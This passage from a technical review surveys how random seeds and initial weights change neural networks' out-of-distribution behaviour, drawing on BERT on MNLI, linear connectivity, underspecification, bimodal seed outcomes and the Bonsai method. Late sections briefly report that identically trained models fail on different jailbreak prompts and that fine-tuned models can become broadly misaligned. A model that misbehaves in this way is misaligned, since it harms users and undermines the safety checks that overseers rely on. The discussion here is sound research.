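Starting the bias at zero, a common choice, rules out this case but not every failure. In Theorem 3.2, the target is active only in a thin cap at the edge of the ball. In high dimensions, a unit with a random starting direction has almost a one in two chance of being inactive throughout that cap. If it is, the correct output is zero wherever the unit is active, so training only lowers the unit's output until it is zero on all the data. The failure would barely show in the final training loss, which is tiny because so few inputs lie in the cap. It would be obvious on shifted data with half the inputs in the cap, because the unit would output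 zero for all of those inputs when the target is nonzero.

Vardi and colleagues also describe the whole region in which a unit is stuck. If the inputs fill a ball of radius $c$, a unit with nonzero weights is stuck whenever $-b/\|w\|\ge c$. This region has positive volume, so a random initialisation can land in it. Normally distributed inputs are unbounded, so the gradient in parts of the region is exponentially small rather than zero, but this makes little difference in practice.

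Unlike a dead zone, this region doesn't depend on disagreement between environments. Weight decay can move a parameter out of a dead zone, but here it leaves $-b/\|w\|$ unchanged if it shrinks $w$ and $b$ by the same factor. If the decay applies only to the weights, the ratio grows and the unit moves further into the stuck region.

### Why wide networks usually cope

A single inactive unit stops a network from learning only if the network has no other units. If each unit independently has a 45% chance of starting inactive, all ten units in a layer will start inactive in about one run in 3,000. The active units still receive gradients and can often fit the data without the rest. In a deep network, changes in the earlier layers also alter the inputs to later units, which can make an inactive unit active.

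Width helps less under the extreme conditions of Theorem 3.1. In the example with $\epsilon=0.01$, at least 90% of units start either inactive on all inputs or active on all of them. A unit that is active on every input acts as a linear function on those inputs, so even a wide layer starts out almost linear.

Inactive units can also affect a network's predictions on new data. Since such a unit outputs zero throughout training, the weights that carry its output to the next layer get no gradient either, so they keep their random initial values, apart from any weight decay. An OOD input outside the range of the training data may activate the unit, which then adds a random contribution to the network's output that can't be detected from the training loss.

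### One hundred BERT models

A run in which everything trains normally can still reach a different solution from other runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

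On new MNLI examples, accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% in all 100 runs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All the runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such subject-object swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

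An accuracy of 0.0% means that the model labelled every pair "implied", as the shortcut predicts. The better runs must have made some use of sentence structure, because a general tendency to answer "not implied" would have lowered their accuracy on pairs with the same kind of word overlap where the first sentence does imply the second. On those pairs, the runs averaged at least 98% on four types of sentence and 83% on a fifth, with standard deviations of at most 5 points. Even the best run was only modestly above chance on the swaps.

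McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a neural network.

### Straight lines between trained models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same MNLI models. They took pairs of models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and built a series of new networks by averaging their weights in different proportions:

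$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

They measured the loss of each network on familiar MNLI data. The two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low for every $\alpha$, and there is a barrier between them if it rises and then falls again.

The five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS were linearly connected to one another, as were the five that did worst. Lines between the two groups tended to cross a barrier in the loss on familiar data, although the groups differ mainly in how they handle unfamiliar sentences.

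The usual measure of a barrier is how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big].$$

This can miss a barrier if the loss first falls on the way from one model to the other. Suppose it starts at 1.0, falls to 0.4, returns to 1.0 halfway, falls to 0.4 again and ends at 1.0. The loss never rises above 1.0, so the barrier height is zero, yet the two low points lie in separate valleys. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any segment of the line:

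$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{\gamma,\beta}\ \mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\ \beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big),\qquad 0\le\gamma,\beta\le1.$$

In the example, the segment between the two low points has a barrier of 0.6, so the convexity gap is 0.6.

Grouping the models by convexity gap gave two clusters, and a model's position relative to them predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap examples. The sharpness of its minimum, which is often used to explain good generalisation, predicted this accuracy poorly. Models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions also formed clusters, which differed in how well they handled changes in word order.

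Models in the larger MNLI basin were more sensitive to sentence structure and did better on word overlap, but they were more prone to the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. For example, they tended to infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Choosing a basin for its score on one OOD test can therefore make another kind of failure more likely.

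Most models in the worse basin stayed there even with longer training. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the edge of the weaker cluster moved towards the better one later in training, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. A basin can therefore trap a run, but the weights keep moving within a region of low loss, unlike those of an inactive unit.

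### What the barriers don't show about cause

These results show that basins and generalisation strategies are correlated, but not that the basin determines the strategy. Something early in training, such as which features the new classifier first relies on, could determine both. The MNLI clusters also differed in their accuracy on familiar data, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge, so the basin might reflect that difference instead. A stronger test would be to push a run across the barrier early in training and check whether its strategy changes.

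A model's basin also doesn't fully determine its OOD behaviour. Models near the boundary between the clusters behaved a little more like models in the other cluster. Averaging the weights of two models that relied on word overlap lowered their loss on HANS, so that basin contains better solutions than the ones training reached. However, accuracy did not always improve when the loss fell.

Even when there is a barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, a curved path of low loss usually connects them. Sometimes a barrier appears only because the two networks have the same units in a different order. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would align their models better and found none, which is plausible because the models all started from the same pretrained BERT.

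Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that the differences are mostly in the last layers. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on word overlap and attached the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another. Switching models at an early layer hardly reduced MNLI accuracy. Switching in the last quarter of the network reduced it considerably when the two models came from different groups, but hardly at all when they came from the same group. The two groups apparently differed mainly in how their later layers used the output of the early ones.

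### Initial weights or data order?

The 100 BERT runs differed in the classifier's initial weights and in the order of the training examples. The classifier has only about 2,300 of the model's 110 million weights, and all the others started from the same pretrained values. The experiment can't show whether the classifier's initial weights or the data order caused the spread in results.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in image models. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, then tested them on three other kinds of object. Four of five runs of a vision transformer trained on random squiggles reached nearly 100% on the new objects, and the fifth did much worse. Two of five runs of a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters did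 much worse than the other three. No other combination of network and training set split this way on all three tests.

Tartaglini and colleagues report that only the batching of the data varied between runs, which would make data order the cause. But each model also had a new linear classifier, and if its initial weights varied too, the runs differed in more than their batches. Five runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure in five is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 70%.

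*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), describes the opposite experiment, in which the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. Small transformers with two attention layers learned to sort lists of 16 numbers, and every trained model in the comparison did so perfectly. Removing the second attention layer left accuracy intact in some models and reduced it to almost zero in others. Only the models that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists.

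The reason is that longer lists contain numbers that are closer together. When $K$ different numbers come from the range 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With $N=128$, this is about 7.6 for lists of 16 numbers and 2 for lists of 64. Models that use one layer have trouble telling close numbers apart, and such numbers are rare in short lists. In this experiment, differences in the initial weights alone produced two kinds of solution that performed equally well in training but very differently on shifted data.

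A few recent experiments vary both the initial weights and the data order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to check strings of brackets, combining five sets of initial weights with three data orders in each of 18 configurations. On the training data, counting the brackets gave the same answer as checking whether they were properly nested. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. Some one-layer networks followed neither rule on OOD strings and instead judged them by their first bracket, although this would have failed on the training data. They may have started doing this early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

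Yang and Park paired initial weights and data orders from different training runs. The best original run scored about 41%, but its initial weights averaged only 15% with other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with other initial weights. The best of the 90 new pairings scored 36%, higher than either of the runs it came from. Each pairing was trained only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. *The FID Lottery*, which measured image quality rather than OOD accuracy, found that the same initial weights could be among the three best with one combination of data order and training noise and among the three worst with another.

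In fine-tuning, the initialisation is the whole pretrained network. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained networks with ten seeds each. The choice of pretrained network accounted for about 74% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. But the seed mattered more for some networks than for others. In a separate test with 14 seeds per network, accuracy ranged from 9% to 31% for one middling network, but only from 5% to 10% for a poor one. Like the middling network, the pretrained BERT may have been a borderline case on subject-object swaps.

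Studies of this kind depend on correctly labelled seeds. The PolyPythias are a public set of repeated training runs of the language model Pythia, including some meant to differ only in initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that these "weight-seed" models share their initial weights and data order with the original run. By the end of training, they were still about as far from the original in parameter space as models trained with a different data order.

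This casts doubt on a finding in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). It used PolyPythia variants of this kind and tentatively concluded that data order matters somewhat more than initial weights for how different parts of the training data contribute. If the runs meant to isolate initial weights all started from the same weights, they can't measure the effect of varying them.

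### How large the initial weights are

The scale of the initial weights can change how often training reaches each solution. When Gatmiry and colleagues drew the weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01, 26 of 100 sorting models used both layers. All 100 did when the standard deviation was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was instead raised to 0.012 in the first. They tentatively suggest that a layer with larger weights gets larger gradients early on, so it learns first and may leave nothing for the other layer to learn.

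This did not always make models more robust. In finding the smallest number in a list, models that relied on only one layer did better on long lists. With two attention heads per layer, all the sorting models handled long lists, whichever solution they had learned. Changing both layers' scales together had less predictable effects. Very large initial weights nearly always led to the one-layer solution, but across intermediate scales the more common solution switched back and forth.

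Smaller initial weights did help in a study of arithmetic by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Four symbols stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. A transformer had to apply two of these operations in turn to a number. Its training data covered 14 of the 16 possible ordered pairs and left out the two that combined subtracting 2 with subtracting 8.

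The initial weights had a standard deviation of $d_{\mathrm{in}}^{-\gamma}$, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to a layer. For 400 inputs, $\gamma=0.5$ gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\gamma=0.8$ gives 0.008. With large initial weights, the model mostly memorised its training examples. With smaller weights, it solved new examples of the 14 known pairs but failed on the missing pairs, and with still smaller weights it solved both. In the middle range, accuracy on the known pairs does not reveal the OOD failure. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that good OOD results often needed initial weights much smaller than the default.

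One possible reason is that large initial weights make the internal representations of different symbols nearly perpendicular. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) reports this in a simple network, which then treated the symbols as unrelated and generalised worse.

*How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) linked poor generalisation to the shape of the function a network computes before training. Gradient descent has little effect on very rapid oscillations in this function, so they can survive between the training points even when the network fits those points perfectly. The paper's experiments tested generalisation within the training distribution, but they show how part of the initial function can persist where the training data do not constrain it.

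Small initial weights don't always make OOD accuracy more consistent, though. In the earlier example where an invariant input $x_1$ and a spurious input are equal in training, $w_1-w_2$ keeps its initial value, and the output is $(w_1-w_2)x_1$ once the spurious input changes sign. Making the initial weights ten times smaller makes this output ten times smaller, so outputs differ less between runs. But if the initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, $w_1-w_2$ is still as likely to be negative as positive. So half the runs classify every test example correctly and the other half get every one wrong, however small the initial weights are.

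## How widely runs of the same procedure differ on shifted data

Training can reach many solutions that fit the familiar data equally well but may behave differently on new data. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have measured these differences by training the same model dozens or hundreds of times. In some experiments the runs differ by a fraction of a percentage point on shifted data, and in others some runs score 100% while the rest score 0%.

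### Underspecification and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Tests on such data can't distinguish these models, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a user gets. One of the models may work well on new data, but nothing in the pipeline makes it a more likely result than the others.

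On ColoredMNIST, the most accurate model on in-distribution data has to use colour, so ordinary training fails in much the same way in every run. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that works on OOD data could match the in-distribution accuracy of one that doesn't, and runs fail to different degrees. A wide spread across seeds on OOD data is therefore a sign of underspecification, while a failure that recurs in every run suggests a structural cause.

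To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary testing leaves open:

- A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them.
- A shifted test uses data from another distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a new type of camera.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks how the output responds. For example, a model that rates the similarity of sentences can compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and then with "a woman is walking".

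For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection. They fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from the same pretrained network. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which artificially corrupts the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar kinds of object in more varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in per cent, with the corruptions at their strongest.

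| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation across the 50 runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary images. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst runs would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. But the spread depends heavily on the corruption, and on ObjectNet it is small. Pretraining on far more data made BiT more accurate on every test, but its runs varied more than ResNet-50's on three of the five stress tests.

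Runs with similar accuracy can also differ widely in their individual answers. On ObjectNet, the accuracies of the ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet two runs disagreed on 51% of the images on average. In many of these cases both answers must have been wrong, since the models were right only about a quarter of the time.

### A good run on one test may be ordinary on the next

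D'Amour and colleagues examined whether robustness is a single quality that some runs have more of than others. If it were, a researcher could pick the best run with one good stress test. The team pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI, the same sentence-pair task as in the 100 BERT runs. All 100 of these larger models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on new sentence pairs from the same genres as the training data.

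The stress tests included HANS, which exposes shortcuts based on shared words, and a suite that adds spelling mistakes or meaningless phrases, or tests numerical reasoning. D'Amour and colleagues measured how similarly two tests ranked the 100 models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy, and ranged from $-0.1$ to 0.2 between HANS and the other stress tests. Some tests of related abilities produced similar rankings. For example, two versions of the spelling test correlated at 0.8.

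If scores on two tests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1, the best of 100 runs on one test would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that test, but on average only a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean on the other. Choosing a run for its HANS score therefore gives almost no protection against the other kinds of shift.

Based on the published statistics, the pretraining seed also accounted for roughly 16% of the variance in accuracy on HANS and 55% on misspelled sentences, although five pretrained networks are too few for a precise estimate.

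### Runs that split into a high and a low group

Runs with the same standard deviation may scatter around one typical result or fall into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used enough seeds to distinguish these patterns. They trained small transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each size. In a second task, with 250 seeds for each size, they trained the models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30, then tested them on sequences of 60.

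At many model sizes, the runs on the addition task split into two groups, one scoring high on the longer numbers and the other scoring low. This suggests an explanation for emergent capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a language model reaches a certain size. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the share of successful runs at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains one model per size sees either 5% or 90% at each size, and the most common result jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third.

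Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on addition. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, first at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. So no seed succeeds below a minimum size, and success depends on the seed across a range of sizes above it.

The way of scoring could in principle create the two groups. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, produces a fully correct answer in 1.5% of cases, and one that gets each right 99.9% of the time does so in 96%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token $x_i$ of a sequence, averaged over the test set $X$:

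$$\mathrm{error}(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i}\,L\big(f(x_{0\dots i-1}),\,x_i\big).$$

The two groups were still there on this measure, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the initial fall came from a smaller share of runs succeeding. A researcher with only a few runs per size could easily mistake this for a general decline in counting accuracy.

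To test larger models without pretraining them repeatedly, Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random weights, and continued training with 80 different seeds. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, one group of runs scored near 0% on the test and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When it made up more than 20%, all the runs scored around or above 25%. Across seeds, the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

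This is weaker evidence about OOD data than the addition task provides, because the models had trained on MMLU questions and the low group failed by not producing answers in the multiple-choice format. The experiment does show that runs can split into two groups when a model starts mostly from pretrained weights, at least when the relevant training data are barely sufficient.

### Runs that never settle

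A run's score can also still be changing when training ends. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can't swim can run" becomes "can the dog that can't swim run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and produces "can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules give the right answer to every question in the training data. On the OOD questions, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one.

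Qin and colleagues used 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Every run reached 100% on familiar questions and stayed there, but the OOD accuracy of some runs kept swinging up and down. To measure this, they saved each model every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation, which is the average change in OOD accuracy from one saved model to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\big|.$$

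A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 saved models. If its accuracy climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the total variation is about 0.007. If its accuracy alternates between 40% and 60% from one save to the next, the total variation is 0.2. The measure misses any swing that begins and ends between two saves.

The stable runs all ended near 0% or 100% OOD accuracy, so each had settled on one of the two rules. Runs with intermediate scores tended to be unstable. Part of the apparent spread between seeds was therefore variation over time within runs, and stopping a few thousand steps earlier or later could have changed which seed looked best. On the original training data, all the runs first fell to 0% after the training loss had levelled off, and diverged only later. If training had stopped before they diverged, the spread between seeds would have been close to zero because every run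 was following the wrong rule.

The composition of the training data strongly influenced which rule the model learned. Besides questions, the data contained statements that the model only had to copy. Statements in which a clause interrupts the main sentence favoured the correct rule, and none of the 50 runs learned that rule without them. When almost all or almost none of the copied statements were of this kind, most runs trained on the same data settled on the same rule. With more even mixtures, more runs oscillated, and the stable runs split between the two rules.

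The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With fewer than five structures among the copied statements, runs were stable but memorised their training data, applying the correct rule only to similar sentences. With five to 20 structures, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the correct rule. Increasing the variety therefore widened the spread between seeds at first, then narrowed it.

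Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 80 seeds and twice as many training steps. With data that mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% OOD accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, so the differences between runs became more extreme.

### Ten seeds of a language model

Runs differ much less in ordinary pretraining of language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies of the Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds per size when combined with the existing models. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks was similar across seeds, larger models did better than smaller ones, and the internal representations developed similarly during training.

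Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model were the two exceptions. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues also modelled each run as a sequence of stages, based on statistics of its weights. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, while these two left one stage early and later returned to previous ones. The deviation began long before accuracy suffered, but predicting the final result reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* likewise treats seed 3 as a training failure rather than ordinary variation between seeds.

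In both exceptions, someone watching the training loss would have noticed the problem without any OOD data, unlike in the question-formation runs that followed the wrong rule.

Van der Wal and colleagues searched for outliers by looking for runs whose accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. This method is better at detecting a single bad run than a split into groups. If three of ten runs fail equally badly and the other seven score the same, each failed run is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. But a split of that size would have widened the range of the middle half of the runs, which they also plotted, so they are unlikely to have missed a large split.

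The benchmarks are a more serious limitation. They were not designed to separate two rules that agree on the training data, and four of the eight were so hard that every model performed at chance, which leaves little room for differences in accuracy. Individual answers still varied between seeds, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally common answers, two runs therefore gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

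Larger language models may differ less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models converged early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare tokens and content words than for common tokens and function words, so an average over ordinary text may understate the differences where they matter.

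Measures of gender bias varied more between the Pythia seeds than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, some of them small, rather than to real differences between models. D'Amour and colleagues had interpreted similar variation as real. In their 100 BERT models, the correlation between a model's sentence-similarity scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, which measurement noise alone would not produce, so at least in that experiment some of the variation was probably real.

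### A distillation method that failed on two of five seeds

Adding a term to the loss can make results far less consistent, even on familiar data. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026) studied distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns partly from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student had 1.5 billion parameters and had to pick which of two to four candidate software functions matched a user's request. Standard distillation adds a term to the loss that pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

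Over five seeds, this method scored 82.0%, 81.1%, 62.2%, 48.7% and 31.5%, and the worst run did about as well as guessing. Without the teacher, six seeds averaged 82.6% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Sumit and colleagues count any score below 55% as a collapse, so the method collapsed on two seeds. They describe the outcome as bimodal, but with one run at 62.2%, the scores look as much like one wide spread as two groups.

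Another variant applied the teacher's signal only to examples the teacher had answered correctly. Its three runs scored 86.5%, 83.8% and 0.9%. In the failed run, the student wrote out its reasoning but almost always stopped before naming a function.

The 111 test requests were new wordings from the same benchmark, so none of this is evidence about out-of-distribution data. Ordinary testing would reveal such a collapse if the developer tested the particular network that will be used.

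Two other variants did not collapse in any of their four seeds. One introduced the teacher's probabilities only after the fourth pass through the data, and the other used only the teacher's ranking of the candidates. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a strong signal from the teacher interacts badly with the student's randomly initialised output layers early in training. That would resemble the problem with IRMv1, where a heavy penalty does the most damage near a random initialisation and delaying it helps. However, the evidence is weak, because a method that collapses on two seeds in five would still avoid collapse in four straight runs 13% of the time, and another variant that used the full signal from the start also did not collapse in four seeds.

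### Fine-tuned language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of fine-tuning usually use only three to five seeds, but they cover larger models. *Sherpa* (2026) trained a language model to teach and measured its students' accuracy afterwards. Over three seeds, accuracy was 72.2% on familiar tasks and 64.4% on OOD tasks, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.6 points. Three seeds are too few to tell whether the two spreads differ, and the task with the largest standard deviation, 5.6 points, was a familiar one.

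In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned to reason in Greek. All three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek and at a similar length, but accuracy varied more between them than it did with any change to the data or training recipe. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. As in the MMLU and distillation experiments, part of a spread in accuracy can come from the form of the answer rather than from what the model has learned about the task.

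In safety-related behaviour, large effects often have the same direction across runs but vary in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning increased a model's harmfulness score with all five seeds in every case. In the most variable case, the score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. The main differences in safety were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread across seeds, but the paper attributes the small differences in instruction-following to noise.

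An average can again hide differences between individual cases. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models with 1 billion parameters each the same kind of safety training. The models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds for each set and two safety-training seeds for each pretrained network. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, then correlated these rates between models.

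| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained network | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data. By contrast, about 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate was due to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. A safety test of one model is only partial evidence about another model trained in the same way. The safety training also included adversarial prompts, so the test prompts are not cleanly OOD, although Chang and colleagues removed those that overlapped.

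In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They varied the learning schedule to try to reach other minima, but found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They did not vary the seed systematically, so this is only modest evidence that some kinds of generalisation are hard to change by taking a different path through training.

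### When the spread is wide, and what the initial weights explain

The spread tends to be widest when a network is about equally likely to learn either of two rules from the training data, and the rules give different predictions on the test data. It can also be wide when a model is only just large enough for a task, or has only just enough relevant data. It is narrow when the training data clearly favour one rule, even the wrong one, so close agreement between seeds does not show that a network relies on invariant features. The spread is also narrow in averages over many tasks where the runs' different mistakes cancel out. Starting from the same pretrained network does not guarantee agreement, since the 100 BERT runs all did so and still differed.

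Most of these experiments cannot show that the initial weights caused the spread, because Zhao, Qin, van der Wal, Sumit and their colleagues used each seed to set both the initial weights and the order or grouping of the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in medical images, changing only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the familiar test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the familiar set, but the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference ($p=0.007$). The sorting experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues, which kept the data order fixed, also shows that changing the initial weights can be enough to change OOD behaviour.

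In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged about as widely when the data order changed as when the initial weights changed.

Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same initial weights and data order. After safety training, models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models built on a single pretrained network. The repeated runs differed only in hardware, software and rounding errors, yet their models differed almost as much as those from different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

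A wide spread between runs that differ only in their initial weights therefore shows that training is sensitive to small changes, but not that the initial weights determine the result. Showing that would require evidence that runs with the same initial weights end up more alike than runs with different ones. There is better evidence that properties of the initialisation, such as the scale of the weights in the sorting experiment, change how often each outcome occurs.

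## Ways to make results depend less on the start

A smoother gradient mask did not free stuck parameters, and annealing a penalty works only if the timing is right. Both methods still rely on one run finding the useful features from one start. Other remedies find a better starting point before the invariance method begins, or combine several runs so that no single start decides the outcome. These remedies may raise average accuracy without making runs more alike, and may also make runs agree on a poor solution.

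### How Bonsai builds a starting point

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proposed Rich Feature Construction, which they also call Bonsai because it keeps cutting back what a network can use. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data, and stop when its accuracy on held-out familiar data no longer improves.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
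3. Train a second network from new random weights. At each step, reduce the average loss of whichever group currently has the higher one.
4. Split the examples again by the second network's answers and add the two new groups to the list. A third network would then minimise its worst loss over four groups, and so on.
5. Train a final network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones. It has one shared body, which computes the features, and a separate linear output layer for each earlier network.

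The last step is a form of distillation. The output layers are linear so that the shared body has to learn useful features. A more powerful output network could reproduce the answers from the raw image without the body learning such features.

ColoredMNIST is an example of why the second network learns something new. The first network relies on colour, so its mistakes are mostly the 15% of images whose colour disagrees with the label. Another network that relied on colour would do well on the images the first network got right and very badly on those it got wrong, whereas the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in both groups. In a logistic model with one weight for the digit and one for the colour, the worst-group loss is lowest when the colour weight is exactly zero.

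When training starts from random weights, a heavy penalty can hold the output near zero before the network has learned any useful feature. After Bonsai, the body already computes both the digit and the colour, so the penalty only has to shift weight from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues also start the new output layer at the average of the earlier output layers, which keeps the output away from zero.

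### Bonsai on ColoredMNIST, and why freezing helped

The table gives test accuracies on ColoredMNIST from a two-round Bonsai start, with standard deviations over ten runs. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues froze the body and trained only the output layer.

| Method | All weights trained | Features frozen |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| V-REx | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
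| SD | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 0.4 |
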